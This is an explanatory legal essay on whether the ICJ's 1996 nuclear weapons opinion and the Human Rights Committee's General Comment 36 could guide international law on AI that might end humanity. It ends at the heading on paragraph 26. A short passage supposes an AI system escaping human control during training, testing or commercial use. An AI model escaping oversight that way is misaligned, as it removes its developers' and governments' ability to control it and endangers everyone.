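# The 1996 ICJ nuclear weapons opinion and General Comment 36 as precedents for AI that could end humanity

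## The courts, treaties and legal terms involved

People describe both nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as able to end civilization. Two United Nations (UN) bodies have said what law applies to nuclear weapons. On 8 July 1996, the International Court of Justice (ICJ, here "the Court"), the UN's principal judicial organ, answered a question from the General Assembly in its opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The judges wrote that such weapons could "destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". They concluded that threatening or using them would generally break the law of armed conflict, but could not decide the case of a state whose survival is at stake. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, a UN body of human rights experts, adopted *General comment No. 36*, which calls the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction incompatible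 with the right to life.

Neither the 1996 ICJ opinion nor General Comment 36 deals with AI that could end civilization, though General Comment 36 has a passage on autonomous weapons. Suppose a company trains an AI system that its own engineers believe has some chance of killing everyone. There is no war, and nobody at the company means any harm. Does the country's government break international law by allowing the work to continue, and does the law on nuclear weapons help answer that? To answer these questions, one needs to know where international law comes from and how much legal weight the two texts carry.

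### Where international law comes from

The world has no legislature, so states make international law mostly by agreeing to it. Article 38 of the International Court of Justice's Statute, the treaty that governs how the Court works, contains the usual list of sources: treaties, custom and general principles of law.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. China, which has a large AI industry, is not bound by the main treaty on the right to life because it signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it.

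Customary international law is unwritten and can bind states that never signed a treaty. A customary rule depends on a general practice among states and a belief that the law requires that practice, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. The belief is usually harder to establish than the practice. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and in the 1996 proceedings some states argued that this abstention expressed a belief that use was illegal. States that relied on nuclear deterrence replied that the circumstances that might justify use had not arisen. Both explanations fit the states' conduct, so that conduct alone cannot show whether a rule exists. Lawyers therefore look for other evidence of what states believe, including General Assembly resolutions. These are not binding, but the Court accepts that they can help to show *opinio juris*, depending on their content and how states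 adopted them. A resolution passed over many negative votes is weaker evidence than a unanimous one.

General principles are the least definite of the sources of international law. The standard example is good faith, which requires a state that has promised to negotiate to make a real effort to reach an agreement.

Article 38 of the Court's Statute lists court decisions and the writings of scholars last, as "subsidiary means" for determining the rules. They are evidence of law and do not create it. In English and American courts, a higher court's precedent binds the lower ones, but international law has no such system. Under Article 59, a judgment binds only the states in that case. The 1996 opinion is therefore a precedent for AI only in a loose sense. It may show how judges would reason about a technology that could end civilization, but no later court has to follow it.

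### The Lotus case and the freedom of states

The usual starting point for questions that no legal rule covers is a dispute over a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court there sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested that Turkey had no right to try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the ICJ.

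France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law giving it jurisdiction. Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it. In 1927 the judges agreed with Turkey on this point. They reasoned that the rules binding states come from the states' own free will, through treaties or accepted usage, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". Lawyers call this sentence the *Lotus* dictum and often summarize it as the idea that states may do whatever international law does not forbid.

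That summary is too broad. The Permanent Court of International Justice then immediately reversed the presumption for one kind of act, by saying that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. The case was also about which courts may try a sailor and did not involve dangerous technology. It is a stretch to read that sentence of the judgment as permitting anything a government does or tolerates at home, whatever the danger to people elsewhere.

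A 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States deals more directly with weapons. The Court held that no rules limit a sovereign state's level of armaments except those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. States quoted both this passage and the *Lotus* dictum in 1996, because the General Assembly had asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "permitted". Some objected that the word implied a state needs authorization. They argued that a state is free to act until somebody proves a prohibition. Other states replied that the *Lotus* dictum did not suit such different circumstances, and that the 1986 passage concerned having arms, not threatening or using them.

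The Court found that it did not have to settle the disagreement, because the nuclear-armed states before it accepted, or at least did not dispute, that international law restricted them. In particular, they accepted the limits of humanitarian law, the rules on how wars are fought and how civilians are protected. The judges added that states make particular weapons illegal by prohibiting them, not by failing to authorize them.

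Anyone who says that a state is acting illegally on AI therefore has to name a treaty the state has joined or a custom that binds it. The rule does not have to mention AI. A general duty to protect people's lives would be enough if it covered the risk of extinction from AI, and most of the legal argument on the subject is about whether it does.

### What an advisory opinion is worth

In contentious cases, the Court settles disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and its judgment binds them. Only states can be parties, so nobody can sue an AI company there. The Court also gives advisory opinions on legal questions from UN bodies. The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask about any legal question. Other UN organs and agencies need authorization and, according to the Swiss government's guide to the procedure, may ask only about matters within their own field.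 States and individuals cannot request an opinion, but states may submit written and oral arguments once a request has been made.

*Lawmaking Through Advisory Opinions*, an article in the *German Law Journal*, explains that states were deliberately denied the power to request advisory opinions so that advice would not become a substitute for litigation. Only bodies that cannot be parties to ordinary cases can make requests. Advisory opinions had critics from the start, including John Bassett Moore, a judge of the Permanent Court, who thought it demeaning for a court to give advice that those who asked for it were free to reject.

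An advisory opinion binds neither the body that requested it nor any state. A dispute over the sea boundary between Mauritius and the Maldives made its legal effect clearer. The boundary depended on who was entitled to the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain administered and Mauritius claimed. In a 2019 advisory opinion, the ICJ had said that Britain must end its administration as rapidly as possible. The Maldives argued that this opinion was not binding and so could not settle the British claim.

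A special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) disagreed. In *Delimitation Mauritius/Maldives* (2021), the judges distinguished between whether an opinion is binding and whether it is authoritative, which the Maldives had conflated. They accepted that the 2019 opinion was not binding, but held that its legal findings carried "no less weight and authority than those in judgments" because the Court had reached them with the same rigour. The chamber gave those findings legal effect and went ahead with the case without Britain. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, commented in *Chagos boundary dispute tips over sovereignty ruling* that the chamber had in effect turned a non-binding opinion into a binding decision, though only between Mauritius and the Maldives.

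As Mauritius had argued, if the Court correctly describes a rule that already binds a state, the state has to obey the rule, whether or not it has to obey the opinion. A government can still say that the Court got the law wrong, but it then needs a legal argument against the most senior court in the system. Only what the Court actually determined has this kind of authority. On the hardest question in 1996, the judges said that they could not reach a conclusion, so there is no finding on it for a later court to adopt.

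An opinion also cannot make new law. Several states objected in 1996 that the Court would have to legislate to answer the question, and the Court replied that it "states the existing law and does not legislate". Judges asked about AI would be under the same restriction.

### What a general comment is worth

The Human Rights Committee is a body of eighteen independent experts, not a court. Its members are elected by the states that have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights ("the Covenant"), a 1966 treaty. The Committee reviews those states' reports on how they are keeping to the treaty, and hears complaints from individuals against states that have agreed to let it do so. It also publishes general comments, each of which sets out how it interprets one of the Covenant's articles. General Comment 36, on the right to life, replaced two comments from the 1980s.

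A general comment does not bind states either, and its standing is less settled than that of an advisory opinion. In 2010, in a case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Court said it should give "great weight" to the Committee's reading of the Covenant but had no duty to follow it. In 2021, in a case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, it declined to follow another committee's reading of the treaty on racial discrimination.

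The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law, produced a draft in 2025 under which the work of expert bodies can serve as a subsidiary means of determining the law, in the same broad class as court decisions and scholarship. Under the Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018), nobody should presume that a state accepts an expert body's interpretation just because it has said nothing. So a state's failure to object to General Comment 36 does not by itself mean that the state agreed to it. A lawyer who relies on the comment has to show that its interpretation of the Covenant is correct, and can cite the Committee's expertise as support.

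### The right to life and the crime of genocide

The Committee was interpreting Article 6 of the Covenant, whose first paragraph reads: "Every human being has the inherent right to life ..."

The word "arbitrarily" means that Article 6 permits some killing, such as killing in genuine self-defence. The requirement that the law protect life is the most promising part for AI, because it means states must do more than refrain from killing people. The Human Rights Committee interprets it as covering reasonably foreseeable threats from private persons and companies. Because Article 6 does not mention war or weapons, some states argued in 1996 that it did not apply to nuclear arms.

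The Genocide Convention of 1948 is much narrower. Article II lists five acts:

- killing members of a group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically
- imposing measures to prevent births within it
- forcibly transferring its children to another group

Each of these is genocide only if the victims belong to a "national, ethnical, racial or religious group" and the perpetrator intends to destroy that group, wholly or partly, "as such". Lawyers call the second requirement genocidal intent. It is demanding because knowing that many members of a group will die is not the same as aiming to destroy the group. An attack that killed millions could therefore be a grave crime of some other kind without being genocide.

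Article 6 does not require intent. The Human Rights Committee interprets "deprivation of life" to include foreseeable and preventable harm, whether caused by an act or an omission. AI developers presumably do not want to kill anyone, so a legal argument that depends on their intent will probably fail. An argument based on what a government could have foreseen and prevented has a chance.

### Developing, possessing, threatening and using

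Whether a dangerous capability is lawful also depends on what someone does with it. Developing it means researching, building and testing it. Possessing it means keeping it available, and threatening to use it means signalling to someone a readiness to use it. Using it means putting it into operation, which for a weapon means firing it.

States have often regulated one of these acts but not another. The 1985 Treaty of Rarotonga, which set up a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific, forbids its parties to make, acquire or possess nuclear explosives but does not expressly ban their use. The 1963 test-ban treaty restricts testing but leaves existing arsenals in place. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention goes further and prohibits possession.

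The line between possessing a weapon and threatening to use it is not always clear. Deterrence works only if other states believe that the owner of a weapon would fire it, and some governments argued in 1996 that possessing nuclear weapons is therefore already a threat. The Court answered that this depends on what use of force the owner has in mind. The General Assembly had asked only about threat and use, so the Court did not rule generally on whether a state may build or keep nuclear weapons. The Human Rights Committee also addressed developing, acquiring and stockpiling them.

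With AI, training a model is development, and storing the finished model is possession. A government could threaten an enemy with an AI system or use one in an attack, as it could with a missile. But many people who worry about extinction have in mind a system that escapes human control while a company is training or testing it, or during ordinary commercial use, without anyone making a threat or deciding to attack. In that scenario the danger comes mainly from development, which the question the Court answered in 1996 did not cover.

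## What the International Court of Justice decided about nuclear weapons in 1996

The request for the 1996 opinion began outside government. In March 1987 Harold Evans, a retired judge in New Zealand, handed open letters to the prime ministers of New Zealand and Australia, asking them to seek an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. A participant in the later campaign tells the story in Peace and Health Blog's *30 Years Later* (2026). In January 1992 three international organizations of lawyers, doctors and peace activists set up the World Court Project to lobby for a request, and the network behind it grew to more than 500 groups. Only UN bodies can ask for an opinion, so the campaigners tried to get two of them to vote for a request.

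The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), voted on 14 May 1993 to ask the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, "in view of the health and environmental effects". In November 1993, Indonesia introduced a draft resolution in the UN General Assembly asking for a similar opinion. It acted on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states outside the Cold War blocs, but withdrew the draft ten days later because disarmament talks seemed to be going well. The group tried again in 1994. On 15 December, France moved that the General Assembly take no action, and lost by 68 votes to 58. The General Assembly then adopted resolution 49/75 K by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, asking the Court to advise "urgently" whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance".

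The Government of the United Kingdom (1995) recounted much of this history in its written statement, as part of its argument that the Court should refuse to answer. It complained that the campaigners claimed to have prepared several governments' statements. The judges replied in paragraph 16 of the opinion that neither the political history of a request nor the distribution of votes would affect their decision on whether to answer.

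The International Court of Justice received written statements from 28 states on the General Assembly's question. In October and November 1995 it heard 22 states, as well as the WHO, which spoke about its own separate request for an opinion. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also spoke, as did Lijon Eknilang, a Marshall Islander who described miscarriages and severely deformed babies on Rongelap Atoll after American nuclear tests.

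### The refusal to advise the World Health Organization

On 8 July 1996 the Court responded to both requests. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), it refused the World Health Organization's (WHO) request by eleven votes to three. A specialized agency such as the WHO can request an opinion only if the General Assembly has authorized it to do so, the question is a legal one, and the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. The Court found that the WHO's request failed only the last condition.

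The judges accepted that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but said that the measures it takes do not depend on whether an attack was legal, because the injuries are the same either way. The World Health Assembly had argued that no health service could cope with even a single nuclear explosion, so prevention was the only remedy, and it required clarity about the law. The judges answered that the WHO may work on prevention only through the functions in its constitution. Under what the Court calls the "principle of speciality", international organizations lack the general competence of states and have only the powers that states gave them and any that their tasks necessarily imply. Questions about force and disarmament belong to the UN itself, and the judges thought that the idea of a specialized agency would lose its meaning if an agency could raise them just by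 showing that a weapon affected its work.

Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma dissented, according to the ICRC's *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases*, an early commentary that supported the refusal.

A specialized agency that wanted an opinion on the legality of dangerous AI would face the same obstacle, because it would have to show that the legal question, and not just the harm, fell within its field. The General Assembly could request an opinion more easily, since Article 10 of the UN Charter allows it to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope.

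### Objections to an abstract question

The Court may decline a request even when it has jurisdiction, but by its own practice it does so only for "compelling reasons". It had never used this discretion to refuse, but several states urged it to do so in this case. The Government of the United States (1995) called the question vague and abstract and warned that an answer could disturb disarmament negotiations. It argued that legality would depend on facts that judges could only guess at, such as the characteristics of the weapon, the military need to destroy the target and the risk to civilians. The British government similarly argued that a court with a real case before it would look at the place, the type of weapon and how immediate the threat was.

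The International Court of Justice rejected these objections in paragraphs 14 to 19. It held that an advisory opinion need not concern an actual dispute and that the Court may answer abstract questions. The judges thought they could identify and apply the relevant rules without writing "scenarios" or evaluating disputed technical and strategic information. States had made opposite predictions about how an opinion would affect the negotiations, and the judges had no means of choosing between those predictions. They agreed to answer by thirteen votes to one, with Judge Oda against, but added in paragraph 19 that whether they could give a complete answer was a different matter.

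Without examining particular scenarios, the Court could say which rules applied, but it would struggle to say whether every possible nuclear strike would break them. It rejected the American and British objection as a reason not to answer, but later gave a lack of facts as one of its reasons for leaving the hardest case undecided.

### The right to life and the environment

The judges then had to decide which branches of law applied. Some states relied on Article 6 of the Covenant, which forbids arbitrary killing. Others answered that the Covenant was meant for peacetime. In paragraph 25, the Court held that the Covenant continues to apply in war, except for provisions that a state may suspend in a national emergency, and that the right to life cannot be suspended.

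The Court held, however, that only the law of armed conflict can determine whether a death caused by a weapon in warfare is "arbitrary" and so breaches Article 6, because that law is the *lex specialis*, the more specific body of law. For example, a soldier who shoots an enemy soldier in combat has usually done nothing unlawful, although the same shooting in a peaceful street would be murder.

The states that opposed nuclear weapons won the argument about whether the Covenant applied and gained little from it, because they still had to prove a violation of humanitarian law. But the passage concerns hostilities. If a company's AI system killed people in peacetime, there would be no law of armed conflict to supply the test, and nothing in paragraph 25 would prevent a court from applying Article 6 directly. (In paragraph 26 the judges added that only the circumstances of a particular case could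 show genocidal intent.)

States also invoked environmental law, citing a 1977 treaty rule against methods of warfare that may cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to nature. They also cited the Stockholm and Rio declarations, under which states must not let activities under their control damage the environment elsewhere. Opponents questioned whether the declarations were binding and argued that the treaties mainly concerned peacetime or were never meant to cover nuclear weapons.

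The Court agreed in paragraph 29 that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other countries and of areas outside any state's control. It described the environment as the living space of people, "including generations unborn", and the basis of their health. But it did not believe that environmental treaties were intended to take away a state's right to defend itself. The treaties do not ban nuclear weapons, but a state must take environmental damage into account when it judges whether an attack is necessary and proportionate.

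The general obligation in paragraph 29 is the more useful part for AI. It covers activities within a state's jurisdiction, which can include those of private companies, and the Court did not confine it to war. However, it is an obligation about the environment, and the Court did not extend it to every kind of danger to people abroad.

### A weapon that could destroy civilization

In paragraph 35, the Court described nuclear weapons as able to destroy all civilization. It explained that nuclear explosions release immense heat and energy and lasting radiation, and that nobody can contain their destructive power "in either space or time". Radiation could harm food and marine life and cause genetic defects in later generations.

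In paragraph 36, the Court said it was "imperative" to take the facts in paragraph 35 into account in order to apply the UN Charter and humanitarian law correctly. The danger to civilization therefore affects how existing rules apply to nuclear weapons. The Court did not recognize a separate rule that makes a technology unlawful because it could end civilization, so paragraph 35 is not enough by itself to show that a government is acting illegally on AI.

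### Self-defence, threats and possession

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. Neither article mentions particular weapons, so the judges applied both to nuclear weapons. Under customary international law, self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate to the attack.

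In paragraph 42 the Court said that the requirement of proportionality might not rule out nuclear weapons in every case of self-defence. A state that meets this requirement must also obey humanitarian law, which limits how it may fight, whatever its reason for fighting.

Some states argued that a nuclear strike could never be proportionate, because it would very probably lead to further strikes and widespread devastation. The United States called the assumption of inevitable escalation "speculative in the extreme". In paragraph 43 of its opinion, the Court declined to "embark upon the quantification of such risks" or to ask whether any tactical nuclear weapon was precise enough to limit them. It said only that states considering a nuclear response should bear the risks in mind.

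The judges did not say how probable the destruction of civilization must be before an act becomes disproportionate, and they left the first assessment to the state considering the act. The lack of a threshold is a serious gap for applying the opinion to AI, where the argument is largely about how likely a catastrophe is.

The Court was clearer about threats. It stated in paragraph 47 that if using force in a given case would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. For example, a state may not threaten another to obtain territory or to make it change its economic policy. The European Leadership Network's *Thirty years later, the ICJ’s advisory opinion on nuclear weapons still matters* (2026) relates this rule to Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats during the war against Ukraine and to remarks by Donald Trump about the war in Iran.

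The judges applied the same reasoning to possession. In paragraph 48, they accepted that a state's possession of nuclear weapons may justify the inference that it is prepared to use them. That preparedness is an unlawful threat if the state intends aggression, or if the defensive use it envisages would necessarily violate the principles of necessity and proportionality. The judges did not say whether any existing nuclear policy was an unlawful threat, and in paragraph 67 they declined to rule on deterrence.

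In paragraph 50, the Court also declined to consider a government's use of nuclear weapons within its own borders. The General Assembly's wording could have covered such use, but no state had discussed it. The opinion therefore contains no ruling on a government that endangers its own population with nuclear weapons.

### The search for a specific ban

In paragraphs 52 to 73, the Court looked for a prohibition on nuclear weapons, starting with treaties, because states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them. Some states relied on old bans on poison and poisonous gas, the latest from 1925, because radiation poisons its victims. The United States answered that ordinary explosives also give off toxic fumes but are not considered poison weapons. The Court found that states had always understood these treaties to cover weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate. The conventions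 on biological and chemical weapons did not prohibit nuclear weapons either, as each deals with its own kind of weapon.

Other treaties restrict where states may keep or test nuclear weapons and who may acquire them. Some states saw these treaties as signs that a total ban was emerging, while others argued that it would make no sense to regulate the possession of a weapon that nobody could ever lawfully use.

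The Court concluded that the various treaties on nuclear weapons could be seen as "foreshadowing a future general prohibition" but did not amount to one. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, for example, forbids its Latin American members to use nuclear weapons, and in a protocol the five recognized nuclear powers promised not to use them against those members. But the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each reserved the right to reconsider if a member committed aggression with the support of a nuclear power, and none of the treaty's parties objected. In 1995 the five powers gave similar assurances to non-nuclear states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but all except China made an exception for an attack carried out in alliance with a nuclear power.

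The Court then considered whether customary international law prohibited the use of nuclear weapons. Such a rule would require *opinio juris*, a belief among states that they are legally bound to follow it. The Court could not find this belief because states were "profoundly divided" on why nobody had used a nuclear weapon for fifty years.

The General Assembly had been declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal since 1961, but its first resolution on the subject passed by only 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions, and several later ones also met substantial opposition. The judges also noted that in the 1961 resolution, the Assembly derived the illegality of nuclear weapons from general rules of warfare. If a specific customary ban had existed, the Assembly could simply have referred to it.

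The United States wanted the Court to go further and hold that no customary ban could arise over the objections of the nuclear powers, whose interests it would affect most. The Court did not adopt that argument, but in paragraph 73 it described a tension between "nascent *opinio juris*" against nuclear weapons and a "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence". By this reasoning, widespread alarm about a technology does not create a customary ban while important states still openly rely on it.

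### Humanitarian law and the weapons of the future

The judges found no specific ban, so they considered the general rules on how wars are fought. In paragraph 78 they named two "cardinal principles". States must distinguish civilians from combatants, so they may never target civilians or use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. They must also avoid causing combatants unnecessary suffering, meaning harm beyond what is unavoidable in achieving a legitimate military aim. According to paragraph 79, these fundamental rules bind all states, whether or not they have ratified the treaties containing them.

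In paragraph 86 the Court held that humanitarian law covers all forms of warfare and all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". A few people had doubted that it applied to nuclear weapons, because most of its rules are older than those weapons and the conferences that drafted the modern treaties had set the nuclear question aside. None of the states before the Court took that position, and Britain, Russia and the United States each said explicitly that the law of war governs nuclear weapons.

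The judges found support in the Martens Clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. When no treaty covers a situation, the clause keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The campaigners had high hopes for this wording and collected signed "Declarations of Public Conscience" to show what the public thought.

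The British government replied that the Martens Clause could not by itself make nuclear weapons illegal, and that one would still have to find a customary rule against them. The Court made less of the clause than the campaigners had wished. It called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, and cited it in paragraph 87 as confirmation that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, but did not find that public conscience had outlawed them.

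Several states also invoked neutrality, the rule that warring parties must respect the territory of states outside the conflict. Nauru argued that this rule covers damage that spreads across a border as well as invading troops. The Court agreed that neutrality applies in every international armed conflict, whatever the weapons, but did not say what it requires in the case of fallout.

The Court's clearest statement about future technology is in paragraph 86, which says that humanitarian law applies to all kinds of weapons, including "those of the future". An army that uses AI to choose targets therefore cannot claim that the law is too old to apply. But the statement is limited to warfare and weapons, so it does not cover a commercial AI system that escapes control in peacetime.

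### "Scarcely reconcilable" with the law of war

All participants agreed that humanitarian law applied, but they disagreed about whether it prohibited every use of nuclear weapons. The Court reported their arguments in paragraphs 91 to 93. The British government said that a low-yield nuclear weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians. Other states argued that blast, heat and radiation are uncontrollable, so nuclear weapons can never be used in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

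The Court accepted neither the argument that limited use of nuclear weapons could be lawful nor the argument that every use would be unlawful. In paragraph 94, it said it had no sufficient basis for deciding whether the first argument was valid, because none of the states making it had specified the precise circumstances that would justify a small strike or shown that one would not escalate into an all-out exchange. In paragraph 95, it said that the use of nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but that it could not conclude "with certainty" that every use would violate that law.

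In paragraph 96, the judges also considered every state's right to survival, and therefore to self-defence when its survival is at stake. They noted the long-standing practice of deterrence and the reservations that nuclear powers had attached to their promises. In paragraph 97, they concluded that they could not say definitively whether a state may use nuclear weapons in such an extreme case of self-defence.

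### The duty to negotiate disarmament

The Court raised disarmament in paragraph 98, although the General Assembly had not asked about it. The Court thought that continuing disagreement about such deadly weapons would damage international law, and that complete nuclear disarmament was the best way to end the disagreement.

The legal basis was Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which each party promises to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament. In paragraph 99, the Court read this as a duty not only to negotiate sincerely but "to achieve a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, through those negotiations.

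Unlike a builder finishing a house, a state cannot conclude a disarmament treaty alone. The Court did not say how to tell which state is at fault when negotiations fail or never begin, or exactly whom the obligation binds. In paragraph 100, it wrote that the obligation "formally concerns" the 182 states then party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and noted that nearly all states had taken part in adopting unanimous resolutions on disarmament. The Marshall Islands later tried to enforce the duty in court. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2026), a campaigner's post on the Peace and Health Blog, credits the finding with helping to start the process that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

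The Court based this duty on a specific treaty promise, so the duty does not extend to AI by analogy. Anyone arguing that states must negotiate limits on dangerous AI would need to find a comparable promise or another rule that requires them to negotiate.

### The six replies

Paragraph 105 sets out the Court's formal answers.

| Reply | What the Court answered | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | Neither custom nor any treaty specifically authorizes the threat or use of nuclear weapons. | Unanimous |
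| B | Neither custom nor any treaty contains a comprehensive and universal ban on the threat or use of nuclear weapons as such. | 11 to 3 (against: Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry, Koroma) |
| C | A nuclear threat or attack is unlawful if it is contrary to Article 2(4) of the Charter and fails to meet all the requirements of Article 51. | Unanimous |
| D | A nuclear threat or attack should also be compatible with humanitarian law and with treaties and other undertakings on nuclear weapons. | Unanimous |
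| E | The threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict. But the Court cannot conclude definitively whether it would be lawful or unlawful in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. | 7 to 7, settled by the President's casting vote |
| F | An obligation exists to negotiate in good faith, and to conclude, nuclear disarmament in all its aspects under strict and effective international control. | Unanimous |

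The Court has fifteen seats, but only fourteen judges took part, which made a tie possible. President Bedjaoui and Judges Ranjeva, Herczegh, Shi, Fleischhauer, Vereshchetin and Ferrari Bravo voted for reply E. Vice-President Schwebel and Judges Oda, Guillaume, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry, Koroma and Higgins voted against it, for partly opposing reasons. Bedjaoui's casting vote broke the tie and made reply E the Court's answer.

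The judges voted once on both sentences of reply E, so the tally does not show how many supported each. In Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a campaigner argues that the real result was ten to four against the legality of nuclear weapons, since three of the judges who voted no did so only because they thought every use was illegal. That is a reasonable count of the judges who considered nuclear use at least generally unlawful, but it does not show a majority for a complete ban, because the seven judges who voted yes also agreed to leave the case of state survival undecided.

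### What reply E leaves open

According to Peace and Health Blog, people disagreed about reply E from the start. Some saw it as a victory for disarmament and some as a loophole. Others concluded that nuclear use could not be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, because the Court had been unable to say that it was. That last conclusion does not follow from the text, because the judges said they could not determine whether such use would be "lawful or unlawful". Governments that cite reply E as permission and opponents who cite it as a total ban are both claiming a ruling the Court did not make.

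The Court did not define survival. A state might say that its survival is at stake in very different situations, such as when an invader is about to abolish it, when most of its people may die, or when its government may fall. The opinion also leaves unclear whether an ally's survival counts. Paragraph 97 refers to a state's own survival, but reply E refers to the survival of "a State", which could include an ally under attack.

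Russia's 2014 military doctrine is weak evidence that the opinion influenced policy, although the campaigner treats it as the best evidence. In it, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack endangers the state's existence. But the doctrine also allows a nuclear response to any weapon of mass destruction used against Russia or its allies, whether or not a state's survival is at stake.

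The word "generally" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nuclear use is always unlawful except, perhaps, when a state's survival is at stake, or that it is unlawful in most cases, with other exceptions also possible. The Court's reasoning favours the second reading, because the judges said in paragraphs 94 and 95 that they could not rule on limited strikes, and they did not confine that remark to states facing destruction. Paragraph 104 supports relying on the reasoning in this way, because the Court said there that its reply rests on all the legal grounds in the opinion, read together.

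Reply E also has to be consistent with reply D, in which all fourteen judges agreed that any nuclear attack should comply with humanitarian law. Reply D contains no exception for a state in extreme danger, so it is hard to read reply E as allowing such a state to ignore the rules that protect civilians. A more cautious reading is that the judges were unsure whether a nuclear attack in such an emergency could ever comply with those rules.

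A state under attack might fire a low-yield nuclear weapon at enemy warships far from any coast. The British government gave a similar example, which the Court reported without accepting. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate self-defence and comply with humanitarian law. Under the first sentence of reply E, it would "generally" be unlawful. The judges did not find that it must be unlawful, even if the state's survival was not at stake, but they did not find it lawful either, because nobody had shown them that such a strike would stay limited.

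If the state fired at a city to kill its inhabitants and force the enemy to surrender, the attack would break humanitarian law whatever weapon it used. The Court did not discuss such an attack separately, but it said in paragraph 78 that states must "never" make civilians the object of attack, and in paragraph 79 it called the fundamental rules of humanitarian law "intransgressible". If the target were instead a military headquarters inside the city, the state could deny that it was attacking civilians as such. The United States argued in 1995 that the legality of such a strike would depend on the importance of the target, the effects of the weapon and the risk to civilians. The Court's remark that nuclear weapons are "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law weighs heavily against that defence. The judges gave no definitive answer for a state that also claimed to be fighting for its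 survival.

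## The argument that using nuclear weapons is genocide

Some of the states that opposed nuclear weapons in 1996 argued that using them would be genocide, as well as a violation of the law of war. If the Court had agreed, it could hardly have left open, in reply E, whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, because international law allows no exception to the ban on genocide, even for a state in extreme danger. The ban applies in both peace and war. The Court had also said in a 1951 opinion that the principles behind the Genocide Convention bind even states that never joined it.

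### The steps of the argument

The International Court of Justice summarized the argument in one sentence of paragraph 26. Written out as premises, with the unstated steps supplied, it goes like this:

1. Using nuclear weapons would kill an enormous number of people.
2. In certain cases, the victims could include people of a particular national, ethnic, racial or religious group.
3. The effects of nuclear weapons are well known, so if a state uses them without taking those effects into account, one can infer that it intended to destroy the group.
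4. Killing members of such a group with that intent is genocide under Article II of the Genocide Convention.
5. Therefore, using nuclear weapons is genocide in those cases.

The Court attributed the genocide argument only to "some States", and the United States also did not name the states it was answering. The United States filed its reply on 20 June 1995, the last day for written statements on the General Assembly's question. That same day it filed comments on other states' submissions in the World Health Organization's case, so it had presumably seen the argument there.

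The premise about enormous numbers of deaths is plausible for an attack on a city but doubtful for a low-yield weapon fired at warships. The premise about protected groups is easy to satisfy, because a nation counts as a group and almost any attack on a foreign country kills its nationals. But the argument's proponents claimed this second premise only for "certain cases", so the argument could not show that every use of nuclear weapons is genocide.

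The argument's main difficulty is its premise about intent. A person who causes a death may have failed to think about the danger, knowingly taken a risk, been practically certain that the death would follow, or wanted it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A state that has "omitted to take account" of its weapon's effects sounds careless or reckless, which falls far short of intending to destroy a group.

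A more charitable version of the argument is that the effects of nuclear weapons are so well known that any government that used them must have known what would happen. That is a reasonable inference about what the government knew, but the argument must also infer that a government intends to destroy a population if it goes ahead knowing that its act will do so.

### The American reply

The United States addressed genocide last among twelve arguments based on the law of armed conflict. It called the claim that using nuclear weapons is genocide a "serious misstatement" of the elements of the crime. It argued that even the deliberate killing of large numbers of people is not genocide without demonstrated intent to destroy a protected group as such. It accepted that such killing might break other rules of humanitarian law.

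The American lawyers also argued that people can commit genocide with any weapon "from firearms to poison gas", and that this does not make the weapon illegal. Many of the killers in Rwanda in 1994, for example, used machetes. Article II supports the lawyers' argument, because it defines genocide by acts and intent, without mentioning weapons.

Both points are valid objections to a general ban. They are less helpful to a government accused of genocide over a particular attack, because the United States conceded that a nuclear strike could be genocide with sufficient evidence of intent. It did not say what evidence would be sufficient.

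### The answer in paragraph 26

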